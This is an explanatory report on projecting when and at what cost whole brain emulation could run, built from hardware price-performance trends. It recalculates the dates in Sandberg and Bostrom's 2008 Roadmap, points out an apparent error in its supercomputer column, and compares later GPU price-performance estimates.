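# Projecting Dates and Costs of Brain Emulation from Hardware Price Trends

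## What is being forecast, and in what quantities

Whole brain emulation, popularly called "uploading", is a proposed technology for running a particular brain on a computer. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run that model on hardware powerful enough for it to behave essentially as the original did. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), a technical report that grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford, described the steps emulation would require. Later writers usually call the report the Roadmap.

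The Roadmap includes a forecast. It estimates how much computing power and memory an emulation of a human brain would need, then extends the historical trend in how much of each a dollar buys to find the year in which the trend would meet that need. Forecasters have used much the same method since.

People want such a year mostly for practical reasons. Funders choosing between scanning, modelling and hardware would like to know which is likely to lag. Governments would like some warning. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) expected emulation to bring software intelligence, human skills that people could copy like files, and new ethical problems, and he thought adapting to these changes might take decades of early, worldwide effort. A date also allows comparison with other technologies. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom listed the risk that artificial intelligence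 would overtake emulation. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* covers when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and whether it could then reduce the risks. None of these uses needs an exact year, and Sandberg hoped for an "order of magnitude estimate" of how imminent the technology is.

### Emulation and simulation

The difference between simulation and emulation, which are near synonyms in ordinary speech, matters here because it affects how much a computer has to calculate. Sandberg and Bostrom took their usage from computer science, in which a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of cause and effect behind them, at some chosen level of description.

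They also gave a version in symbols. Let a system have a state x(t), an input I and an output O(t). A rule f turns each state into the next one, and a rule g turns the state into output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the first system if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first system if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

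Requiring an exact match is too strict for a brain. A chaotic system drifts away from any copy that starts in even a slightly different state, and as few as three neurons can behave chaotically. So Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation may then behave differently from the original, as long as the original could have behaved that way.

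*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) kept this distinction and illustrated it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary contains far less information than the writer's brain, and many different inner states could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

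A project's name is a poor guide to which of the two it offers. In November 2026 a Stanford institute announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The model could predict brain scans well, but it would not emulate any of these people, because it pools their data and starts from imaging signals rather than anyone's wiring. The fruit-fly model that the company Eon Systems showed in March 2026 comes closer to emulation, since its wiring follows a real insect brain and its activity drives a simulated body, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that it cannot form memories.

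Because of cases like the fly, Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on several scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the capacity of connections to change. A network whose connections never change is at the simulation end of that last scale. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons. A model can meet all their minimum requirements and still be a poor likeness of the brain, so researchers have to measure fidelity separately.

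The most demanding target that Sandberg and Bostrom examined in any depth is an emulation of one individual, meaning a model that has most of the original brain's memories and skills and whose activity is closer to that brain's than to any other's. They set aside whether the emulation would be conscious or would be the same person.

### Neurons, compartments and levels of detail

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals through branching fibres called dendrites. When its voltage rises past a threshold, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down another fibre, the axon. A synapse is the junction where one neuron signals to another. Synapses differ in strength, and long-term memory depends on changes in those strengths. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that a human brain has 10¹¹ (a hundred billion) neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses.

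The simplest models treat each neuron as a single point. In a real neuron, the voltage at the tip of a dendrite can differ from the voltage in the cell body, and some branches seem to do a little computing of their own. More detailed models therefore divide the neuron into short pieces called compartments. Each compartment has one voltage, and together they form an electrical circuit that the computer can solve. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, many researchers think two to five compartments per neuron are often enough, while the most detailed models use thousands.

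How fine to go is the choice of a level of detail, meaning the finest biological structure that the model represents. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels from the neuroscientist John Fiala. Four of them matter most for forecasts, and each one keeps everything in the level before it:

- Spiking neural network (level 4): individual neurons and their connections, with the timing of spikes and the changing state of synapses.
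- Electrophysiology (level 5): adds the electrical state of the cell membrane, compartment by compartment, including the ion channels, which are pores that let charged particles through.
- Metabolome (level 6): adds the concentrations of small molecules in each compartment, such as the neurotransmitters that carry signals across synapses.
- Proteome (level 7): adds the concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes.

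Levels 1 to 3 are coarser and model brain regions or averaged groups of neurons. Levels 8 to 11 are finer, ranging from protein complexes through single molecules to quantum effects. The estimated computing requirement rises from 10¹⁵ operations per second at level 3 to 10³⁰ at level 9.

The scale rests on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that at some level, finer details stop affecting what happens above. Computers have this property. An emulator of an old games console can ignore the electric currents in the original chips because only the logic operations matter. Turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting the large eddies requires calculating the small ones too. Emulation is feasible only if the brain has a level below which a modeller can ignore the details, and neuroscientists do not yet know which level that would be.

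### Speed, memory and real time

The usual measure of computing speed is FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that can have a fractional part. A petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ of these per second and an exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸.

Requirements in FLOPS come from counting the operations a simulation performs. Sandberg and Bostrom quote figures by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich for the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one millisecond. The integrate-and-fire model, which adds up inputs and spikes at a threshold, takes about 5. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the ion channels, takes about 1,200. Multiplied by 1,000 milliseconds per second and 10¹¹ neurons, these figures give 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS for the first model and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the second. Neither total includes synapses or dendrites, which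 in practice account for most of the computation.

To interpret a FLOPS figure for a machine, readers also need to know the number format, since chips process 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones, and whether the figure is for peak or sustained performance. Peak performance is the speed the maker advertises. Sustained performance is the speed a given program reaches, which is lower, often because the processors are waiting for data.

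An emulation also needs enough memory, which is measured in two ways. Memory capacity is the number of bytes a machine can hold, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can move to its processors each second. A machine can be fast enough for an emulation but have too little memory. For example, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple mouse-brain emulation would need around 0.1 petaFLOPS and one to two terabytes of memory. One Blackwell Ultra, an Nvidia AI chip, can do the arithmetic fast enough but holds only 288 gigabytes.

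Bandwidth can be the tighter limit even when the model fits in memory. Many simulators update every neuron and synapse each tenth of a millisecond, or ten thousand times per simulated second. If the model occupies one terabyte and the processors fetch all of it at every update, the memory has to deliver ten thousand terabytes per simulated second. When the model is spread over many chips, the bandwidth of the links between them can also be too low.

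All of this assumes, by convention, that the emulation runs in real time, so that one second inside the model takes one second outside. Sandberg noted that a slower emulation needs proportionally less computing power, so a project that accepts a slow one could succeed earlier. A model running at a tenth of real speed needs a tenth of the FLOPS and bandwidth, but just as much memory capacity, because the whole brain still has to fit in the machine.

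### Price-performance and decade time

Forecasters convert a hardware requirement into a cost using price-performance, the computing speed or memory that one dollar buys after adjustment for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) is a typical series. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs many calculations at once. GPUs are the most common kind of accelerator, a chip built for massively parallel arithmetic. Makers now design accelerators mainly for AI. The series gives peak 32-bit speed per dollar of purchase price, excluding electricity, cooling and infrastructure.

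Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, also uses peak speeds and purchase prices, and it counts only the price of the accelerator, not the server around it. Dividing a brain's computing requirement by the resulting speed per dollar underestimates the cost, because a working machine also needs servers and networking and never quite reaches its peak speed.

Price-performance has grown more or less exponentially for decades, and there are several ways to express the pace. Sandberg and Bostrom used the decade time, D, which is the number of years a quantity takes to grow tenfold. (The "decade" is a factor of ten and has nothing to do with ten-year periods.) If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then after D years it has grown by g multiplied by itself D times, and this has to equal 10:

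gᴰ = 10, so D = 1 / log₁₀(g)

Growth of 40% a year means g = 1.4. The logarithm of 1.4 is about 0.146, so D is about 6.8 years. Growth of 90% a year means g = 1.9, with a logarithm of about 0.279, and D is about 3.6 years.

Other authors prefer doubling times, which can be multiplied by 3.32 to get decade times. One row in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* gives the same growth rate in three forms, as 4.4 years to double, 14.7 years to grow tenfold, and 0.068 orders of magnitude (tenfold steps) per year.

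Decade time suits this subject because the requirements differ by powers of ten. Suppose an emulation needs a thousand times more computing power than a budget buys today. That is three tenfold increases, so the wait is three decade times, or about 20 years at 40% annual growth and about 11 years at 90%.

### Two dates and two costs

Forecasts of brain emulation can refer to at least two dates and at least two costs, though people often speak as if there were only one of each.

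The hardware date is the year in which a given budget first buys enough hardware for real-time emulation at a given level of detail. It comes years earlier for a project with a billion dollars than for one with a million, and much earlier for a spiking network than for a proteome model.

The arrival date is the year in which a working emulation first runs. That also takes a scan of a brain and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a valid model. In the model by Sandberg, emulation arrives once the last of the three is ready:

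arrival date = max(hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

If the hardware were ready in 2040 and the neuroscience in 2070, emulation would arrive in 2070 at the earliest, and cheaper chips would not bring that date forward. A trend in hardware prices supplies only the first of the three terms. For a given budget, level of detail and running speed, it sets a lower bound on the arrival date.

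Cost can mean the price of buying the machine or the price of running it for an hour. If a $100 million computer runs around the clock for five years, or nearly 44,000 hours, its purchase price comes to about $2,300 an hour. Electricity, cooling, repairs and staff add to that. Energy may be a large expense. Sandberg left it out of his model, but he thought it could well constrain emulation, especially if hardware was the last obstacle.

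The relevant cost depends on who is paying. A research group that wants to run an emulation briefly to see whether it works does not need to own the computer, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected that such a project might share a supercomputer with others. A company that wanted to employ emulations would compare the hourly cost of running them with a human worker's wage.

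## The basic calculation: from a requirement to a date or a bill

Four numbers determine a hardware date: the computing speed an emulation needs (C, in FLOPS), the speed one dollar buys in a starting year t₀ (p₀, in FLOPS per dollar), the decade time of price-performance (D, in years) and the budget (B, in dollars). If price-performance grows tenfold every D years, then in year t a dollar buys

p(t) = p₀ · 10^((t − t₀)/D)

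and the budget buys B times that. The hardware date T is the year in which the budget buys exactly what the emulation needs, so B · p(T) = C. Dividing both sides by p₀ · B leaves 10^((T − t₀)/D) = C/(p₀ · B), and taking logarithms gives

T = t₀ + D · log₁₀(C / (p₀ · B))

The logarithm is the number of tenfold increases between what the budget buys in the starting year and what the emulation needs, and each increase takes D years. On a graph, T is where the rising line of affordable computing power crosses the flat line of the requirement. Sandberg calls this the "intersection method" and credits it to the philosopher Toby Ord, who took part in the 2007 workshop.

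The requirement, the starting price and the budget enter the formula only as a ratio, so a requirement that is ten times too low and a budget that is ten times too high each move the date D years earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that their counts of neurons, compartments and molecules were "quite debatable", but they saw no need for exact numbers because a tenfold error would shift the date by only about five years.

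An error in D is worse, because the formula multiplies it by the number of steps. Adding one year to the decade time delays the date by five years if five steps remain, and by twelve years if twelve remain. Forecasts for very detailed models therefore depend much more on the growth rate than forecasts for simple ones do.

Emulating a smaller brain brings the date forward, as a bigger budget does. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human. If the computing requirement scales with synapses, a mouse emulation needs three fewer tenfold increases in computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that it would therefore come 19 or 11 years before a human emulation, depending on which of two growth rates they use. A macaque has 14% as many synapses as a human, so its emulation would come only 5.4 or 3.2 years earlier.

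### Reading off a bill instead

The same equation gives the cost of the hardware in a chosen year:

cost(t) = C / p(t) = (C / p₀) · 10^(−(t − t₀)/D)

The hardware for a spiking-network emulation that needs 10¹⁸ FLOPS would have cost about $97 billion in 2008, at the roughly ten million FLOPS per dollar that Sandberg and Bostrom give for that year's fastest supercomputer. If the price falls tenfold every 3.7 years, the cost drops below $10 billion in 2011 and reaches $1 million in mid-2026.

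The calculation can also give an hourly bill. Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, estimated that computing cost about 10⁻¹³ dollars an hour for each FLOPS. At that price, the requirements in the Roadmap came to hourly bills of about $100,000 for a spiking network, $1 billion for an electrophysiological model and $1 trillion for a metabolome model. Grace then asked when each bill would fall to $100 an hour, the price of a well-paid person. The bills would have to fall tenfold three, seven and ten times, respectively. With each tenfold fall taking about four years, they would reach $100 in 12, 28 and 40 years, or in 2027, 2043 and 2055.

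A bill for the present year is more reliable than a projected date because calculating it doesn't require a growth rate. The hourly bills for 2015 could be wrong if the estimates of how much computing a brain needs or what computing cost that year are wrong, but they don't depend on prices in 2040.

Hourly budgets are easy to convert into purchase budgets. Grace estimated that a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid around $50 an hour should be worth about $1 million. Sandberg thought that emulations would start to compete economically with people at roughly $1 million each. These estimates make $1 million a natural budget for a commercial forecast, although a first scientific demonstration might attract much more money.

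### The argument in six premises

The formula is only algebra, so a forecast that uses it correctly can fail only through its inputs and through whatever it leaves out. Written out in full, the argument for emulation by year T needs six premises:

1. A model at a given level of detail is enough for an emulation, and running it in real time takes C operations per second and M bytes of memory.
2. Price-performance keeps improving at the measured rate until T.
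3. Brain simulation can use the operations that the price-performance figures count.
4. The memory becomes affordable no later than the processing does.
5. Someone will spend B on the machine.
6. By year T, researchers have a suitable scan of a brain and can turn it into a valid model.

If all six premises hold, a working emulation can run in year T. Without the premise about scans and models, the argument still gives a date for the hardware, but not for the emulation.

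The list is close to one that Sandberg gave in 2014. Besides the hardware, the scan and the neuroscience, he required a project with enough money to buy the computer. He left memory out because he expected projects to meet the storage requirement many years before the processing requirement. He also set no separate condition that a brain model be able to use the operations that a price series counts. That condition matters more now that hardware makers design the cheapest operations for AI, though it probably looked minor in 2008.

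Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated this problem in a footnote, where they mentioned a debate about whether consumer graphics chips should count as offering computing power at around $0.2 per gigaFLOPS (10⁹ FLOPS). At that price, a dollar bought nearly 500 times as much computing power as in their supercomputer example. Using this price in the date formula would make every supercomputer-based date about ten years earlier, but only if a brain model runs well on such chips.

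The hardware date would be later if chips improved more slowly than assumed, and earlier if a mathematical shortcut lowered C by updating synapses with fewer operations. Sandberg and Bostrom thought such shortcuts could possibly reduce C drastically, but they did not include any in their dates.

The premises are also not equally well supported by evidence. Computers improve because of large markets unrelated to brain emulation, so there are decades of price data to extrapolate. Techniques such as handling large amounts of brain tissue or reading a synapse's function from an image have few researchers and little commercial demand, and Sandberg and Bostrom called these areas the hardest to forecast. The calculation uses hardware trends largely because those are the trends that exist, while forecasters still rely on expert judgement for scans and models. In *How far are we from human brain simulation*,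 an article from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, Muir (2026) suggests that researchers may be only a few years from reproducing how a small animal's brain works, and that human emulation "might happen in our lifetime".

### What the Roadmap calculated

Zanichelli and colleagues describe the Roadmap as having been the field's reference document, and other writers have used its dates for years. Its two main tables, one for memory and one for processing, start with the number of things a model has to track.

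The spiking model has 10¹⁵ connections, each stored in eight bytes. The electrophysiological model has 10¹⁵ compartments, each with ten one-byte state variables. The metabolome model has 10¹⁶ compartments and tracks a hundred chemicals in each, so it stores 10¹⁸ quantities. To get the processing requirement, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of items by the operations each needs per update and by the number of updates per second. They assumed a thousand updates per second for the spiking model and ten thousand for the two finer models.

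The dates in the table below are the earliest years in which $1 million would buy enough memory or enough processing for one human emulation. "Commodity" means ordinary off-the-shelf computers.

| Level of detail | Processing needed (FLOPS) | Memory needed (terabytes) | Memory date | Processing date, commodity trend | Processing date, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
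| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 10,000 | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 |

Sandberg and Bostrom fitted decade times (the time for a tenfold improvement) of 4.8 years for memory, about 6.4 years for commodity processing and 3.7 years for supercomputers. They regarded the commodity trend as the cautious estimate and the supercomputer trend as the optimistic one. For a $1 billion "Manhattan project", they subtracted 14.4 years from the memory dates, 19.1 years from the commodity dates and 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates. Each adjustment is three times the matching decade time, because a budget a thousand times larger removes the need for three tenfold improvements. On the commodity trend, the $1 billion dates are 2023, 2049 and 2068.

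The printed processing requirement for the spiking network, 10¹⁸ FLOPS, is a tenth of what its listed inputs imply. The processing table lists 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations per item and a thousand updates per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOPS. The printed total would be right with one operation per connection, which may be the intended figure. Using 10¹⁹ would delay the spiking date by one decade time, or 3.7 years on the supercomputer trend and 6.4 on the commodity trend. Later writers have used the printed 10¹⁸, and the recalculation below does too.

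### Recalculating the dates

The Roadmap prints its price formulas in an appendix, so anyone can check the dates. The formula for commodity computers is

MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 · 10^(0.88(t − 2007)/5.6)

where one MFLOPS is a million FLOPS. The 5.6 is the decade time for a different measure of speed, instructions per second, and the 0.88 converts it to floating-point operations. Dividing 5.6 by 0.88 gives a decade time of 6.36 years.

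In 2007, $1 million bought 2.33 × 10¹² FLOPS. Reaching the spiking requirement would take 5.63 tenfold increases, the electrophysiological requirement 9.63 and the metabolome requirement 12.63. At 6.36 years per tenfold increase, the waits are 35.8, 61.3 and 80.4 years, giving dates of 2042.8, 2068.3 and 2087.4. These match the printed 2042, 2068 and 2087 if the authors rounded down to whole years. The same calculation reproduces the column's dates for the coarser and finer levels.

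The supercomputer column does not reproduce. Its formula starts from Roadrunner, a machine that IBM built for Los Alamos National Laboratory. TOP500's *June 2008* (2008), an edition of the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists it in first place with a measured speed of 1.026 petaFLOPS. Sandberg and Bostrom put its price at about $100 million, which works out at 10.26 MFLOPS per dollar:

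MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 · 10^((t − 2008)/3.7)

By this formula, $1 million bought 1.026 × 10¹³ FLOPS in 2008. The spiking requirement was 4.99 tenfold increases away, so the wait is 4.99 × 3.7 = 18.5 years and the date is 2026. The electrophysiological requirement was 8.99 tenfold increases away, which gives 33.3 years and a date of 2041. The metabolome requirement was 11.99 away, which gives 44.4 years and a date of 2052. The printed dates are seven or eight years earlier than these.

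They do reproduce if the calculation starts from Roadrunner's full 1.026 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS, as though $1 million had bought the whole machine. The next table includes decimals only to show the rounding.

| Level of detail | Printed date for $1 million | Recalculated, starting from $1 million of Roadrunner | Recalculated, starting from the whole machine (about $100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 2019 | 2026.46 | 2019.06 |
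| Electrophysiology | 2033 | 2041.26 | 2033.86 |
| Metabolome | 2044 | 2052.36 | 2044.96 |

The whole-machine starting point also reproduces the printed dates for the four finer levels that have one, up to 2111 for a model of single molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore seem to have forgotten to divide by the price of the machine, which would mean that the column headed "$1 million" holds dates for about $100 million. A hundredfold difference in budget is two tenfold steps, or 7.4 years, which matches the gap.

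A footnote in the Roadmap supports the same conclusion. The coarser population model, which averages over groups of neurons, needs 10¹⁵ FLOPS (one petaFLOPS), and the supercomputer column gives 2008 as the year when $1 million buys that much computing power. The footnote to this date cites Roadrunner, which passed a petaFLOPS in May of that year but cost a hundred times as much.

The $1 billion adjustment also shows the problem. Subtracting 11.1 years from the printed spiking date gives 2008, which implies that $1 billion could have bought enough processing power in the year the report came out. But it would have bought only about ten Roadrunners, with a combined speed of 10¹⁶ FLOPS, one hundredth of the requirement. Using the recalculated dates, a $1 billion project could buy its hardware in 2015 for a spiking network, 2030 for electrophysiology and 2041 for the metabolome.

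Other explanations of the printed dates fit less well. The appendix has a third formula, for the speed of the 500th-fastest computer in the world, with a decade time of 3.92 years. As printed, it gives that computer about nine million FLOPS in 2008. The units must be wrong, since TOP500's *Highlights* (2008) puts the entry level of the list at nine trillion. With the units corrected, the formula gives 2027, 2043 and 2055, which do not match the printed column either, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought such a computer would cost around $10 million anyway.

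A more generous reading is that the $1 million was meant as a share of a larger machine. The authors expected that an emulation project might split the cost of a supercomputer with other users. A budget of $1 million would buy 1% of a $100 million computer, or about 18 days of its five-year working life. The printed dates would be right for a project that needed only 18 days. But in the neighbouring commodity column, $1 million is the price of the entire machine, and nothing in the table suggests that the two columns use the money differently. On the shared reading, the $1 billion project would buy 1% of a $100 billion computer, and other users would have to pay for the rest.

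Uncertainty about prices does not justify the dates in the column. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for an error of at least a factor of ten in their supercomputer price, and a factor of ten moves each date by 3.7 years in either direction. The cheapest working machine they cited, a small "personal supercomputer" called Microwulf, cost $48 per gigaFLOPS in 2007. That was about half Roadrunner's price per gigaFLOPS, and starting from it gives a spiking date of 2024. They also thought that custom-built hardware might improve the ratio of performance to price by a factor of ten to a hundred. A hundredfold improvement would be enough to bring the date back to 2019, but the formula does not include any gain from custom hardware. Jackson and Jackson (2008), in *IBM Computer Achieves Petaflop Performance*, reported a price of around $130 million for Roadrunner, which would add about five months to each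 recalculated date and leave the whole years unchanged.

There seems to be no published correction. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, repeated the estimate that $1 million would buy the necessary hardware "around 2019 to 2044". Grace quoted both columns three years later without questioning either. She caught a different error in the same report, a conversion formula that gives FLOPS where it should give MFLOPS. She judged her own extrapolation basically in line with the printed dates.

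Grace's prices fit the recalculated dates better than the printed ones. She put the purchase price of computing in 2015 at about $3 per gigaFLOPS, so $1 million bought 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS. With her decade time of four years, the date formula gives 2028 for a spiking network, 2044 for electrophysiology and 2056 for the metabolome. These dates are two to four years later than the recalculated ones and nine to twelve years later than the printed ones.

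Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are detailed enough. After the correction, this still holds on the supercomputer trend, though the date moves from 2033 to 2041. The date for metabolome-level emulation moves from 2044 to 2052, past mid-century. The correction also narrows the gap between the dates from the two processing trends, from 23 years to 16 at the spiking level and from 43 years to 35 at the metabolome level. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from the difference in growth rates. The starting prices differ by a factor of only about four, but each tenfold improvement takes 2.7 years longer on the commodity trend.

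The first of the printed dates, 2019, has passed, so we can check it against real prices. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, put the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about $1 billion for 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS. At that rate $1 million bought 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS, which is 2,500 times too little for the spiking network listed for 2019. Even the whole of Fugaku fell short by a factor of 2.5. Nvidia's V100 chip was much cheaper per FLOPS at peak performance, at about $10,000 for 10¹⁴ FLOPS. A hundred of them would have cost $1 million and reached 10¹⁶ FLOPS, which is still a hundred times too little, and the servers to run them would have cost extra.

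The corrected formula does better, but not in every comparison. It predicts that $1 million would buy about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS in 2020, which is less than twice the V100's peak but about 45 times what Fugaku delivered per $1 million. The commodity formula predicts 2.6 × 10¹⁴, which is fairly close to Fugaku and far below the V100. Correcting the starting point accounts for the missing factor of a hundred, but the date still depends on which machines the forecaster prices and how quickly they improve.

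## Price-performance: what is measured and how fast it has grown

People often defend the premise that price-performance will keep improving by citing Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular pace, which he put at two years in 1975. Transistors are the tiny electrical switches that make up a chip. But an emulation project has no use for transistors as such. It needs speed, and the date formula needs the amount of speed that a dollar buys:

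speed per dollar = speed per transistor × transistors per dollar

Moore's law gives neither factor on the right. A chip with twice as many transistors is no better value if it costs twice as much, and it may be no faster if the program can't use the extra transistors. Converting Moore's law into a price-performance rate of tenfold every 6.64 years assumes that the price of a chip stays the same and that its speed rises in proportion to its transistor count. These assumptions held fairly well for several decades.

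### How transistors, speed and cost came apart

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and engineers call the pattern Dennard scaling. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by 30%, so that it takes up half the area. The smaller transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast, and it can run on a voltage 30% lower. The power it uses is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), times the voltage squared, times the switching frequency:

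0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

Each transistor therefore uses half the power in half the area, and a square millimetre of chip gets no hotter than before. A chip of the same size has twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, so it can do about 2.8 times as much work using the same power.

This stopped when voltages got so low that transistors leaked current even when switched off. If the voltage stays constant, the same shrink and increase in frequency give 0.7 × 1 × 1.4 ≈ 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as the old one in half the space, so the chip produces twice as much heat per square millimetre. Chip designers responded by holding clock speeds roughly steady and using the extra transistors to add more processors working in parallel.

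According to Sandberg and Bostrom, Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons in 2005 on a cluster of 27 processors with a clock speed of 3 GHz. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090*, a top consumer graphics card from 2025, has 21,760 processing cores, each with a lower clock speed of 2.41 GHz. Speed per chip has kept growing, but only for programs that can split their work into thousands of simultaneous pieces.

Transistors per dollar have followed a separate trend. The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing a silicon wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. Finer manufacturing fits more transistors on each wafer but needs more steps and more expensive machines, so the cost per transistor falls more slowly than density rises.

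Two Nvidia data-centre chips give a rough idea of recent progress. The P100 of 2016, made with a 16-nanometre process, has 15.3 billion transistors. The GB300 of 2025, made with a 4-nanometre-class process, has 208 billion, nearly 14 times as many, partly because Nvidia joined two large pieces of silicon in one package. Epoch AI puts the GB300's price at about 5.5 times the P100's launch price after inflation, so a dollar bought about 2.5 times as many transistors after nine years. Doubling every two years would have given about 23 times as many. The prices include Nvidia's profit and the memory attached to each chip, so manufacturing cost per transistor may have fallen faster, but a project paying market prices doesn't benefit from that.

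### The fits behind the 2008 dates

Sandberg and Bostrom measured speed per dollar directly rather than deriving it from transistor counts. They used records of off-the-shelf computers compiled by John McCallum, converted the prices to 2007 dollars and fitted exponential curves. Speed, in millions of instructions per second, had grown tenfold every 7.1 years, while speed per dollar had grown faster, tenfold every 5.6 years, because computers were also getting cheaper.

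Brain simulation is mostly heavy numerical work, and instructions per second are a poor guide to how well a machine handles it. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore also fitted a trend to results from LINPACK, a benchmark that measures how fast a computer solves large sets of linear equations. By this measure, speed per dollar grew tenfold only every 7.7 years (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.2 years), though the data were sparser.

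The commodity dates in the Roadmap use 6.36 years, which comes from converting the instruction trend with an exponent of 0.88, rather than the directly measured 7.7 years. The same appendix elsewhere calls an exponent of 0.8 "probably a safe assumption", which would give 7.0 years. There were grounds for preferring the larger dataset, but the direct measurement showed slower growth than the figure used.

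The choice of period matters even more. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted 20-year stretches of the instruction data separately, the decade times clustered around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years. Growth was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s, which they thought might reflect the spread of cheap home computers with weak processors. Decade times also varied by price class, from 4.3 to 7.1 years, with the cheapest machines improving fastest.

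The next table shows how these choices change the year in which $1 million buys the 10²² FLOPS needed for an electrophysiological emulation. Every row starts from the same 2007 commodity price and needs the same 9.63 tenfold improvements.

| Growth rate taken from | Decade time for FLOPS per dollar | Hardware date |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest 20-year stretch of instruction data | 4.0 years | 2045 |
| All instruction data, converted (the Roadmap's choice) | 6.4 years | 2068 |
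| LINPACK measurements | 7.7 years | 2081 |
| Slowest 20-year stretch of instruction data | 9.9 years | 2102 |

The rows use the same assumptions about brains and budgets. Switching from converted instructions to measured floating-point speed delays the projected date by 13 years, and the choice of period changes it by 57 years.

Sandberg and Bostrom give the range of 3.5 to 8.7 years beside their formula and call it a 95% confidence interval. That label is generous, since the range is a spread of fits to different periods. The proper statistical interval around the 5.6 years is only 5.3 to 5.9, but it measures only how precisely the data determine a single growth rate, if there is one. The 20-year fits suggest that there isn't. The wide range therefore better represents the uncertainty in a forecast that runs 60 years ahead, but the dates in the Roadmap's tables don't include it.

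### What has happened since 2008

After the Roadmap, GPUs became the usual hardware for heavy parallel arithmetic, and most later studies of price-performance measure them. Epoch AI assembled data on 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Their 32-bit speed per dollar grew by about 33% a year, or tenfold every 8.2 years (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 9.0 years). For the 91 models with a known price and 16-bit speed, 16-bit speed per dollar grew tenfold every 7.6 years, with a wider interval of 5.6 to 12.0 years. Both rates are slower than the one the Roadmap used for its commodity dates.

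A project with a fixed budget would presumably buy the GPUs with the most speed per dollar. When Epoch AI looked only at the best GPU by that measure in each month, the time for a tenfold improvement lengthened to 9.8 years. GPUs that machine-learning researchers had used improved faster, taking 6.9 years, though the researchers may simply have been buying better cards as their budgets grew. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has talked of a 25-fold improvement every five years, which means tenfold every 3.6 years. Epoch AI found that the overall trend was far slower.

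Earlier measurements of the same thing gave very different answers. Epoch AI lists an estimate of 5.0 years for 32-bit speed per dollar by the Median Group, a research organisation. Asya Bergal of AI Impacts got 14.7 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 10.0 for 16-bit and 6.1 for a combined 16-bit multiplication and addition. Epoch AI found errors in the Median Group's work, which the group has since corrected. It also thought Bergal's method used too few data points (nine, in the 16-bit case). The 470-GPU figure is the best supported of these, but its data end in 2021.

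Newer figures mostly describe AI chips, and only the latest shows faster growth than the 470-GPU study found. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, October 2024), written for Epoch AI, reported a rate equivalent to a tenfold gain every 8.8 years. Epoch AI's latest series covers chips sold from 2023 to 2025 and shows growth of 49% a year, or tenfold every 5.8 years.

The series behind that last figure counts "bit-operations", meaning operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so one 32-bit operation counts the same as four 8-bit ones. It also averages over everything customers bought each quarter. This average grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then climbed steeply as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. From the first quarter to the last, it grew about 40% a year, less than the fitted 49%. The series covers only three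 years and includes one big product change, so it is a weak basis for a forecast spanning decades.

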